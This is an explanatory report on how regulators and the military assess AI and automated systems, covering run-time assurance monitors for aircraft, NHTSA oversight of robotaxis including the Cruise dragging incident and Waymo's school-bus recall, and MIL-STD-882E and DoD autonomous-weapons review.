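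EASA has proposed detailed specifications for AI trustworthiness in response to the European Union's AI Act. Comments closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not yet published its responses, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. In June EASA also released a new draft of its guidance that covers reinforcement learning and level 3 automation. The FAA's project-by-project approach helped an early applicant reach an agreed method sooner, but other companies can learn from it only to the extent that the FAA and Collins publish the details. Europe's approach gives everyone the same text, but it risks setting requirements before anyone has tried to meet them.

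### A monitor and a safe backup

Run-time assurance avoids some of these difficulties. Nobody can fully verify the network, so a simple, verified monitor watches the aircraft and hands control to a safe backup before the network can cause an accident. *GURU* (2026) traces the idea to the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001. ASTM International's standard F3269-21 gives recommendations for such systems, and *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) calls run-time assurance the most likely near-term route to certifying advanced control systems.

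Call the set of safe states $E$. A state includes the aircraft's position, speed and direction. The network's controls are $\pi_n$ and the backup's are $\pi_r$. The monitor needs a smaller set $R$, containing the states from which the backup can still keep the aircraft safe:

$$R = \{x \in E : \text{starting from } x,\ \pi_r \text{ keeps the aircraft in } E\}$$

At each check, the monitor lets the network act only if every state the aircraft could reach before the next check is also in $R$. Otherwise the backup takes over. An aircraft that starts in $R$ therefore never leaves $E$, because it stays in $R$ while the network is in control, and the backup can still keep it in $E$ after the monitor switches. The argument holds for any network, including one that produces random commands, but it depends on the monitor having the aircraft's true state, on a correct model of which states could follow,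 and on the backup working.

For the landing aid, the backup could be a conventional autopilot that breaks off the approach and climbs away. The following figures are invented. The aircraft descends at 3.5 metres a second, the monitor checks its path every half second, the engines take two seconds to respond, and the aircraft then accelerates upwards at 1 metre per second squared. After a dangerous error, it could lose this much height before it starts to climb:

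$$3.5 \times (0.5 + 2) + \frac{3.5^2}{2 \times 1} \approx 15 \text{ metres}$$

The monitor must therefore act at least 15 metres above the ground, plus a margin for errors in the measured height. If the engines take five seconds to respond, the minimum rises to 25 metres. Below the minimum height, the wheels may touch the ground whatever the monitor does, so it must confirm before then that the aircraft is over the runway.

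*Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, a 2023 paper on vision-based landing, describes a design that similarly limits the network to one step of the runway search. A conventional program tracks the runway's corners from one image to the next, and radio and satellite guidance remain available. Lower-level flight controls prioritize keeping the aircraft flying safely over responding to the camera's input.

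The best-known working system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, has no neural network. It has been in US Air Force F-16s since 2014 and compares the aircraft's predicted path with a terrain map. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity. The unpredictable controller in this case is the pilot, who may have lost consciousness. The system is good evidence that a simple monitor can protect an aircraft from a controller that nobody can verify, at least when the danger is mapped terrain.

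Engineers have also tried run-time assurance with neural networks. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites a flight test of a collision avoidance network with run-time assurance, by Cofer, Sattigeri and colleagues, and a study of aircraft taxiing.

Run-time assurance could also lower the assurance level a neural network must meet. For a catastrophic failure, ARP4754A can allow engineers to develop one part of a system to level A and an independent part to a lower level, though not below C. If the monitor and backup met level A, the landing aid's network might need only level C, the highest level the new standard covers. This may be harder in Europe, where Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA allows no reduction merely because a network is part of a larger system.

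### Can a simple monitor recognise danger?

Safety now depends on the monitor and the backup. Suppose the network gives dangerous guidance on one landing in 10,000, and the limit for catastrophes is one in a billion landings. The monitor may then miss at most one dangerous case in 100,000. Showing this by testing would take 300,000 real dangerous cases without a miss, which would require about 3 billion landings. Engineers must therefore be able to verify the monitor by analysis, so it must be simple and precisely specified.

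That is hard to achieve if the danger is visible only to a camera. A program that decides from an image whether the runway is there needs much the same perception as the network it checks. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) says that if the monitor relies on AI to process its inputs, that AI needs the monitor's higher level of assurance. The designer then still has the original problem of assuring an AI component.

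Some monitors check for signs that the network may not handle an input reliably, such as an image unlike its training data or a low confidence score. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) compares ways of monitoring a runway detector's inputs, behaviour and outputs. Such checks can catch many errors, but *GURU* cites research showing that uncertainty estimates become less accurate when conditions differ from the training data, which is when the monitor is most needed.

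The FAA asks in its roadmap why a backup that can guarantee safety isn't the primary system.

*Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) suggests an answer to both objections. Flying a planned route is far more complex than predicting whether an aircraft will be safe over the next few seconds, so the monitor can be simpler than the controller. The backup can be simpler still, because it does not have to complete the flight. In the paper's example, a six-rotor drone cuts its motors and opens a parachute. This limits the force of the landing, but the drone does not complete its delivery and could still cause harm if it comes down on a road. A monitor that switches to the backup too readily would also end many flights unnecessarily.

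The paper trains the switching rule by reinforcement learning, which can better balance safety against avoiding unnecessary parachute landings. But this makes the monitor a learned system too, so it faces the same objection it was meant to answer. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* allows for a learned monitor where engineers can specify the switching logic exactly, because they may then be able to prove that the monitor follows it.

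How well the reply works depends on what the monitor has to detect. Satellite navigation accurate to five metres may be too coarse to guide a landing along the centre line, but it can show that an aircraft is 30 metres to one side of it, and therefore off a runway 45 metres wide, so a monitor for that danger needs no camera. Maps don't show a fuel truck that has strayed onto the runway, so to detect one the monitor would need radar, a warning from the control tower, or a pilot looking out of the window.

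## Judging automated vehicles already on the road

Manufacturers certify their own cars to the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover features such as brakes, lights, seat belts and airbags. None of the standards tests how an automated driving system drives. Many of the robotaxis run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, are Jaguars with a steering wheel and pedals, and they can meet every standard regardless of how their software handles a junction. Some states, including California, require a permit for driverless service, but the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) normally judges the software only by how it performs once it is on the road.

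### From a report to a recall

NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation looks for signs of a defect in crash reports, complaints and the news. A case can go through five steps:

1. The office opens a preliminary evaluation, which describes the suspected fault and the vehicles that may have it.
2. It asks the manufacturer for data, such as similar incidents and recent software changes.
3. If the concern remains, it may begin a more detailed engineering analysis.
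4. The manufacturer files a recall report, or NHTSA orders a recall after giving the company a chance to respond.
5. If the failures continue after the recall, the office can open a recall query into whether the fix works.

Most manufacturers start a recall before NHTSA orders one, and they can do so at any stage. Recalled robotaxis seldom go to a garage, because the company owns the fleet and can update the software itself, sometimes before it files the recall report. When the update comes first, the report is mainly a public record of what went wrong.

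### The crash-reporting order

NHTSA used to learn of crashes involving automation haphazardly, from journalists, local police or companies that volunteered the information, according to its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). In June 2021, it issued a Standing General Order requiring the manufacturers and operators named in the order to report such crashes. The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving under the conditions they are designed for, and "Level 2" systems, which steer and control speed while a person supervises.

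A company must report a crash to NHTSA within five calendar days if the system was engaged in the 30 seconds before impact and the crash was serious enough. PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes* lists a death, a trip to hospital and an airbag deployment among the qualifying criteria. A collision with a pedestrian or cyclist also qualifies. The 30-second window prevents a company from leaving out a crash because the software handed control to a person just before it. Companies report less serious crashes of automated driving systems once a month.

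These terms took effect on 16 June 2025. The previous version gave companies one day to report the most serious crashes and required an update after ten days. The amendment also ended duplicate reports of the same crash by several companies, and monthly reports from companies with no crashes. It dropped some kinds of crash that had seldom led NHTSA to follow up, but most previously reportable crashes must still be reported.

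Between the amendment and the end of 2025, companies reported 517 crashes involving automated driving systems and 787 involving Level 2 systems. NHTSA says its follow-up with companies contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls by July 2026. One investigation concerns a Waymo car that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. The child had run out from behind a double-parked car and had minor injuries. NHTSA (2026) records that Waymo told the agency the same day and filed the required report five days later.

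### What the crash reports leave out

The order does not require companies to report how far their vehicles drive, so the federal data alone cannot be used to compare crash rates per mile. A company with 100 crashes would have one-tenth the crash rate of a company with 50 if its vehicles had driven 20 times as far.

Companies also fill in the forms differently. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compiled 2,450 crashes from the federal files and found that Waymo marks a driverless car as having no operator, while Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, marked its cars as having a remote operator. A researcher who counted only cars marked as having no operator as driverless would select 456 crashes from 2021 to 2024, 455 of them Waymo's.

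Tows also distort measures of crash severity, because fleet operators collect any car that cannot resume driving by itself, however slight the damage. Only the automated vehicle was towed in 791 crashes, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle was. When Jang counted any tow as severe, automated vehicles appeared to have ten times the human share of reversing crashes, but no reversing crashes remained when Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle.

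The companies also write the crash descriptions. Among 112 crashes in which the form recorded an airbag deployment, at least 20 descriptions did not mention it. Jang used a language model to judge from the descriptions which vehicle had struck the other. In 26 crashes the damage suggested that the automated vehicle had struck the other, but the model gave that answer in only seven, apparently because it followed the company's account.

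### The Cruise crash of October 2023

An incomplete account can also hide the most important part of a crash. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, struck her and stopped. It then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

The software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. To reduce risk, Cruise had designed the car to pull over after some collisions so that it would not block traffic. It did so here with a person underneath, causing further injury.

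Cruise staff met NHTSA and California officials the next day. They tried to show a video of the whole event, but the connection was poor, and they did not mention the dragging. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written reports under the Standing General Order, including the ten-day update. On 24 October California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits, stating that Cruise's vehicles were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide two days later.

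In November Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how they respond after a collision. It estimated that without the change, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about 5 million miles without a human driver, so testing on that scale would probably not have exposed the fault. Engineers could have found it through a hazard analysis that covered what the car would do if somebody were trapped beneath it.

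A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, but did not find that staff had intended to deceive them. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for its incomplete reports. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 fine. General Motors ended its funding of the robotaxi business that December.

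NHTSA can punish a company for a misleading report only if it discovers the omission. In this case there was a video, and several other agencies were asking questions. If the crash had been less conspicuous, the company's account might never have been corrected.

### Comparing driverless fleets with human drivers

Waymo publishes its mileage, so researchers can calculate its crash rates. IIHS made the most independent comparison. Its researchers read reports of 736 public-road crashes from 2021 to 2024 in which the automation was engaged, and judged that people would probably have reported only 22% of them to the police. Of the crashes in that 22%, 89 involved vehicles from Waymo, 50 from Cruise, 10 from Zoox and 10 from other companies (Carrier Management, 2026).

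Of Waymo's 89 crashes, 64 happened in driverless operation, over almost 50 million miles. Collision Repair Mag puts the human benchmark at 900,509 police-reported crashes in about 222 billion miles, in the same areas and years and without freeways. The rates per million miles are

$$\frac{64}{50} = 1.28 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{900{,}509}{222{,}000} \approx 4.06$$

Waymo's rate is therefore 68% lower. With only 64 crashes, chance alone would allow a true reduction of anywhere from about 60% to 76%.

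Waymo had data on 271.3 million driverless miles from Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta by the end of June 2026. The reinsurance company Swiss Re, working with Waymo, looked at insurance claims instead of crash reports. The paper *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the results.

| Comparison | Driverless miles | Human benchmark | Difference | Who did the work |
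|---|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS | About 50 million | Police-reported crashes in the same areas | 68% fewer crashes, 81% fewer injury crashes | Institute funded by insurers |
| Swiss Re and Waymo | 25.3 million | Insurance claims, adjusted for location | 88% fewer property claims, 92% fewer injury claims | Reinsurer and Waymo |
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Local crashes on surface streets, weighted towards the areas where Waymo drives | 82% fewer injury crashes, 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death | Waymo |

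An earlier study by Waymo's researchers found 80% fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles, so the estimate has stayed about the same despite changes in the fleet, the software and the list of cities.

The size of the reduction depends on the type of crash. In Waymo's data, its vehicles had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers. They had seven injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with an expected 93. The reduction is much smaller for front-to-rear crashes, which make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. Waymo had 88 of these, compared with an expected 169.

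Jang compared the mix of driverless crashes from all reporting companies with the mix of human crashes, a method that does not require mileage data. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path make up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. This fits Waymo's results, but the mix of crashes cannot show whether a fleet crashes more or less often than people do.

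### Objections to the comparisons

The choice of benchmark strongly affects the percentage reductions Waymo reports. Its injury-crash rate ranges from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while its human benchmark varies much more, from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The 90% reduction Waymo reports for San Francisco would be 66% against the Phoenix benchmark. Waymo replies that dense streets are more dangerous for everyone, so a fair benchmark must reflect where its cars drive. That is reasonable, but it makes the result sensitive to how the benchmark is adjusted.

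Waymo also raises the injury benchmark because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported to police. Without this correction, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 crashes per million miles and the reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82% to about 74%, so the correction cannot explain most of the difference between Waymo's rate and the benchmark.

The average driver is a lenient standard, but Swiss Re also compared Waymo with recent cars that have modern driver assistance. Waymo still had 86% fewer property claims and 90% fewer injury claims. There is no comparable benchmark for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

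Empty cars are a better reason for caution. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved a car with no passengers, so nobody inside it could be hurt. Among the more serious crashes, somebody was hurt in 14% of those with an empty robotaxi, 44% of those with an occupied one and 66% of those with a human driver. Empty cars account for about 42% of the difference in how often driverless and human crashes cause injury. This weakens the injury figures, but it does not explain why Waymo has fewer crashes or injures fewer pedestrians.

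The IIHS study *Rise of the machines* found that Waymo's cars ran into other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers' cars did, and that other vehicles hit them from behind 40% less often. The second finding provides some evidence against the suspicion among some critics that robotaxis brake abruptly and leave human drivers to run into them.

The results also apply to a limited set of places. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drove only on urban roads Waymo had already mapped. The cities in Waymo's data have little snow, and its human benchmark excludes freeways. IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 4% above the human rate, but Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there. At the overall human rate, a fleet would average about two crashes over that distance. This evidence does not apply to other companies.

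Deaths are still too rare to show whether Waymo's vehicles are involved in fewer of them than human drivers are. Waymo's published figures imply about three crashes with serious injury or death in 271 million miles, where human drivers would have had 58. Chance would not explain a reduction that large, and the true reduction is probably at least 85%. But those figures combine deaths with serious injuries, and at the national death rate human drivers would have only about three deaths over that distance. With so few deaths expected, a somewhat safer fleet and a somewhat more deadly one could easily have the same number.

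IIHS and Waymo both rely on Waymo's own mileage and crash reports, which matters more after the Cruise case. Waymo publishes its data so that others can check its calculations, but they cannot easily check whether it has left anything out. Insurance claims are a useful cross-check, because the people making them have a reason to come forward. An insurance trade group says that insurers still need credible data on the frequency, severity, causes and repair costs of losses (Washington, 2026, *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*).

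There is a strong case that Waymo is safer than the average driver when judged by injury crashes on mapped city streets. Three comparisons with different data and benchmarks agree, and no single objection accounts for the whole difference. Keeping such comparisons up to date will be harder. IIHS concluded that the federal system for monitoring automated vehicles is inadequate for a large expansion, according to CollisionWeek's *IIHS Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash 68% Less Often Than Human Drivers* (2026). Its researchers consider reading every crash description unsustainable as the number of descriptions grows.

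### Robotaxis and stopped school buses

Despite its good crash record, Waymo's fleet had a defect in autumn 2025. American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. On 22 September, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus and then drove around it, close to children who were getting off.

A media report that a Waymo car had driven around a stopped school bus led NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October, according to the agency's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week at the time, and the agency thought similar incidents had very likely happened.

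Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains the cause. The company had designed its cars not to obstruct priority vehicles, such as buses. This caused no such trouble until a software release of 20 August changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way, so it moved on. This illegal and dangerous behaviour came from the interaction of two functions that each made sense on their own.

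Waymo's engineers found the problem in October while investigating an increase in such incidents. The company updated all affected cars between 5 and 17 November, and on 10 December it filed a recall report covering 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 police citations and no collisions. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations.

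The school district in Austin, Texas, had reason to doubt Waymo's software updates. It had documented 19 incidents, and its lawyer pointed out that five of them came after Waymo's letter of 5 November about the updates, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. The district asked Waymo to stop driving when children were travelling to and from school. On 24 November, NHTSA asked in an email whether Waymo had done so or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

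Another incident, on 12 January 2026, had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate, describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a bus and queried a remote assistant in Michigan about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Remote assistance, a safeguard meant to settle doubtful cases, had overruled a correct decision. Five human drivers also passed the bus, so a comparison with people would have made the car's behaviour look ordinary, even though children's safety depends on every vehicle stopping.

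On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the school bus incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing a software fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The agency is now examining whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it has had no citations since March. Both statements can be true, because police do not issue a citation for every violation, and many of the later incidents may date from the winter.

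Waymo assessed the August release before using it but missed the fault. Ordinary driving was unlikely to reveal it quickly. The 12 citations came from about seven weeks and 14 million miles of driving, or one per 1.2 million miles. At that rate, by the rule of three, a test would need about 3.5 million miles of similar driving for a 95% chance of at least one such event. Repeated tests with a stopped school bus could have revealed the fault far sooner if they had included the situations that triggered it.

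The federal crash reports would not have revealed it either, because nobody was hit and the Standing General Order therefore did not require Waymo to report anything. A reporting system limited to crashes will miss dangerous behaviour until it causes a crash. The evidence came instead from bystanders, cameras on school buses, police citations and Waymo's own monitoring.

Waymo's cars have also had trouble around construction zones, which led the company to restrict freeway driving in 2026. It began updating its software on 16 June and returning to freeways on 25 June (Waymo, 2026). In November it recalled 4,488 robotaxis after they entered closed freeway lanes 11 times. According to Hale (2026), the company had no final fix and was keeping its cars off freeways.

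### Exemptions and new rules

In January 2025, NHTSA proposed AV STEP, a voluntary programme to evaluate and oversee the automated vehicles of companies that joined. National Law Review's *NHTSA Proposes National Voluntary Framework for Autonomous Vehicle Oversight* (2025) explains that the programme would have had two levels of participation, depending on whether a system needed a human supervisor. NHTSA has since withdrawn the proposal, citing its own re-evaluation, public comments and progress on other work.

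That other work is part of the AV Framework, which the Department of Transportation announced in April 2025. Its stated aims are to prioritise safety, remove unnecessary regulatory barriers and enable commercial use. The framework included changes to exemptions and the June 2025 changes to crash reporting.

NHTSA used to attach a single set of conditions, if any, to a vehicle's exemption from the standards, and those conditions applied for the vehicle's whole life. It now plans to issue an initial authorisation that fits what the system can already do, and to change it as the software develops or problems appear. A robotaxi might start at low speed in one district and later receive permission to cover a city.

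NHTSA's review of robotaxis before they carry passengers is the nearest thing to federal licensing of driving software, but whether a vehicle is reviewed depends on its hardware. NHTSA would review a robotaxi without a steering wheel, but one with a steering wheel could start carrying passengers without any federal review, even if it ran identical software.

A separate exemption covers research and demonstrations. NHTSA granted it to more than 460 imported automated vehicles between 2016 and 2025 and has since opened it to vehicles built in the United States.

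Proposed changes to the standards in 2026 would reduce the need for exemptions. For instance, vehicles without manual controls would no longer need a gear display or windscreen wipers that meet the federal rules. These proposals concern equipment for a human driver, so they would not require anyone to test the software that replaces the driver.

In March 2026 NHTSA began work on a standard for how automated vehicles drive. The law requires federal standards to be practicable and objective, with tests that a manufacturer can use to check compliance. Testing vehicles on a fixed list of traffic situations would meet that requirement, but developers could tune their software to the list, and the software could still fail in other situations.

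On 24 June 2026, countries including the United States voted at the United Nations for a global regulation on automated driving. It requires manufacturers to submit a safety case, maintain a safety management system and monitor their vehicles in use. For these requirements to apply in the United States, NHTSA would have to adopt them through its own rulemaking. The SELF DRIVE Act, a House bill introduced in early 2026, also proposed a requirement to prepare a safety case.

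Such a duty would not have been enough to prevent the school bus incidents. Waymo already uses a safety case and reviews each software release before deployment. A filed safety case would let NHTSA see what the company claims about school buses and challenge the evidence. But to catch the August fault, somebody would have had to recognise that new prediction software could undermine that claim, and retest that claim before the release.

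## Testing and accepting AI in military systems

The Department of Defense buys the systems it assesses, so it can require the evidence it wants by contract before anyone builds them. A contract that applies the safety standard *MIL-STD-882E* requires the programme to keep a hazard tracking system, which records each hazard, the safeguards chosen, the proof that they work and who accepted the remaining risk. The government also gets rights to the test data behind those entries. Civilian transport regulators often lack such data.

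The supply truck from the earlier example, with its camera and neural network, now has nobody in the cab. The programme has already rated failing to detect a soldier as catastrophic, the standard's top severity class, and must decide how much work the software needs.

### From severity and control to a level of rigour

For hardware, the standard combines severity with probability. For software, it replaces probability with how much control the software has, on the grounds that the failure probability of a single software function is hard to determine and cannot come from historical data. Engineers use severity and control to look up a software criticality index from 1 (most critical) to 5.

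| Control the software has | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous: nothing can reliably step in before harm | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Semi-autonomous: independent safeguards have time to step in | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Redundant: a person or another system must complete the command, and several independent safeguards exist | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential: informs an operator, who need not act to avoid harm | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
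| No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At index 1, the programme must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and conduct in-depth safety tests. At index 2 it need not analyse the code, and at index 3 it need not analyse the design either. At index 4 it must conduct only safety-specific tests, and at index 5 it need not conduct any safety analysis or tests.

If the truck's detector alone decides when to brake, its control is autonomous and its index is 1. If engineers add a radar that can brake independently, the detector's control becomes semi-autonomous, but for a catastrophic hazard the index is still 1. Putting a driver back in the cab may not lower it either. A display that tells the driver to brake immediately also counts as semi-autonomous, because the driver depends on it. The index falls to 2 only when the software cannot complete the command by itself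 and several independent safeguards back it up.

If the programme skips any of the index 1 tasks, it must record the software's contribution to risk as high. The programme manager can then pay for the missing work or ask for formal acceptance of a high risk. Under the 2013 instruction described earlier, the service's acquisition executive, who is much more senior than the programme manager, must sign that acceptance.

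If the programme completes the tasks, it uses the results to reassess the hazard, according to slides published by NDIA. A measured error rate can enter the assessment here. Suppose a truck meets a person in its path once every 100 hours, runs for 10,000 hours in its life, and fatally misses one person in 20,000. The expected number of deaths is

$$\frac{10{,}000}{100} \times \frac{1}{20{,}000} = 0.005 \text{ per truck}$$

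or five in a fleet of 1,000 trucks. The standard describes each probability level in two ways, for a single item and for a fleet. A death is "unlikely, but possible" in the life of one truck, which makes it "remote" and the risk serious. But it "will occur several times" in the fleet, which makes it "occasional" and the risk high. The choice of description changes who has to sign. The programme should therefore fix its numerical definitions before anyone knows which side of the line the result falls on.

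Officials must accept the risk before anyone is exposed to it, so a field trial with soldiers nearby needs its own risk acceptance. They must accept the risk again if later experience shows it is higher than they thought.

The standard also ranks safeguards from best to worst: eliminating the hazard, changing the design, adding a device such as the radar brake, adding a warning, and relying on signs, procedures and training. Programmes should avoid using only signs, procedures and training against a catastrophic or critical hazard, so telling soldiers to keep clear of the truck would not be enough.

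### Where the method fits neural networks badly

*MIL-STD-882E* defines software to include computer data as well as instructions, so a network's weights seem to fall within it. But analysing a network's design and code reveals little about what it will do, for the same reasons that concern the FAA. The truck's programme could complete every index 1 task and still not know whether the detector recognises a soldier lying down. The table sets how much scrutiny software needs and, for conventional software, where to apply it. For a network, the programme has to rely mainly on in-depth testing, and the standard does not specify how much is needed.

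By the rule of three, showing a miss rate of at most one in 20,000 takes 60,000 encounters without a miss. It would take 6 million hours of ordinary journeys to produce that many encounters. The programme could instead stage the encounters with dummies, if it can show that the detector responds to dummies as it does to people.

A technical working group identified 62 gaps in MIL-STD-882E, according to 2024 slides from NDIA, and scheduled six meetings between August and October of that year to discuss them. The Air Force was to publish a new edition, MIL-STD-882F, in stages if the responsible committees agreed. That edition does not seem to have appeared by early December 2026, so the Air Force's 2023 revision still applies. The services' detailed guide to the software tasks, the Joint Services Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting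 MIL-STD-882E*, dates from 2018.

### The senior review of autonomous weapons

The truck carries no weapon. If it did, the programme would also have to follow the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which replaced a 2012 directive. The 2023 directive sets rules for design and testing and requires senior officials to approve some weapons twice, but it does not ban any kind of weapon.

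Whether a weapon needs that approval depends mainly on whether an operator selects the target. An **autonomous** weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, even if an operator is watching and can stop it. A **semi-autonomous** weapon engages only the individual targets, or the specific group of targets, that an operator has selected. For example, a drone sent against a particular column of tanks is semi-autonomous, but one sent to search an area for any tank of a given model is autonomous, because a model of tank is not a specific group.

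| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; the Vice Chairman |
| Human judgment | The design allows for it | Demonstrations have shown that operators can exercise it |
| Testing | Plans exist for tests under realistic conditions | Tests have assessed performance under those conditions |
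| Failures | The design minimises their probability and consequences | Safeguards are in place, with monitoring for changes in surroundings, data and use |
| Correction | No separate condition | Tests have shown that engineers can reprogram the system quickly |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

The senior review is not required for semi-autonomous weapons, for supervised autonomous defences that shoot at incoming objects to protect a base, a crewed ship or a deployed uncrewed vehicle, or for weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review if there is an urgent military need. The directive does not cover cyber weapons, mines or unarmed vehicles.

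Under the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons, only the drone that chooses its own targets goes to the three officials, even if both drones use the same network to recognise tanks and it mistakes the same kind of tractor for one. The other is exempt because the operator who selected the column has already looked at it and could have noticed a tractor. This protection depends on how well the operator examined the column. Exempt weapons must still go through the directive's testing.

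A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ so substantially that the earlier approval no longer covers them. The directive does not specify how much retraining of a network counts as substantial. Testers must also show that engineers can reprogram the weapon rapidly to correct bad behaviour, but any change after the first operational tests must be tested again to show that it has not weakened critical safety features. These requirements conflict unless a programme can repeat its safety tests quickly, and the directive calls for automated tools and simulation wherever feasible.

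The directive also does not set an acceptable error rate. The main failure it addresses is the "unintended engagement", the use of force against people or objects that commanders did not mean to attack, including unacceptable collateral damage. Programmes must reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while meeting mission objectives, and the directive notes that this does not mean never firing. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees the research meant to produce minimum thresholds.

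### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

The directive requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise that judgment in advance, by deciding to send the weapon into a certain area for a certain time. Many people wrongly think a person must approve every shot, but CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written about the 2012 version, points out that the policy does not require a "human in the loop" and never uses those words.

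Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* objects that neither version of the policy makes clear what level of human judgment is appropriate. The vagueness is useful in practice because a missile defence system with seconds to react and a drone that searches for an hour leave room for different kinds of judgment. It is also a serious problem for assessors, who can measure whether an operator understood the display but need a standard to decide whether that understanding was enough.

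The Senate Armed Services Committee's June 2026 draft of the annual defence bill would put the review process into law and spell out what human judgment involves, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Operators would have to be able to supervise the system, intervene or end an attack, and take manual control through a fail-safe. They would also have to receive adequate monitoring data, and the system would have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The draft would also prohibit the use of autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

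A tester can check most of these, for example by sending the stop command a hundred times under jamming and recording how often and how fast the weapon responds. But a working stop command does not show that the operator has time to think. Critics at a September hearing in Washington warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate its results, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). Suppose a system proposes 60 targets an hour and a proper check takes ten minutes. Ten analysts could keep up, but two would have only two minutes per target. A record showing that a person approved every strike would then be accurate, but it would be little evidence that the targets were properly checked. Test plans therefore need to include the expected workload and number of staff as well as the controls.

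### Developmental and operational tests

Military testing has two stages. In developmental testing, engineers check whether the system meets its specification and fix what they can. In operational testing, ordinary troops use it in conditions as close to combat as possible. For major programmes, an independent office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), approves the operational test plan and reports the results to the Secretary of Defense and Congress. Congress created the office in 1983 because it did not trust the services to judge their own weapons.

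DoD Manual 5000.101 (December 2024) covers operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, and a DoD guidebook (February 2025) covers developmental testing of AI-enabled systems. Under both, testing continues as the system changes.

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which leads the department's adoption of AI, divides testing into four parts: the model, its integration into the larger system, its use by people, and its performance in operations. Testing the model alone would miss problems that appear only when it is installed or used. The truck's detector might pass a test on stored images but fail in the vehicle because the windscreen distorts the picture. It might also work in the vehicle but raise so many false alarms that soldiers switch it off.

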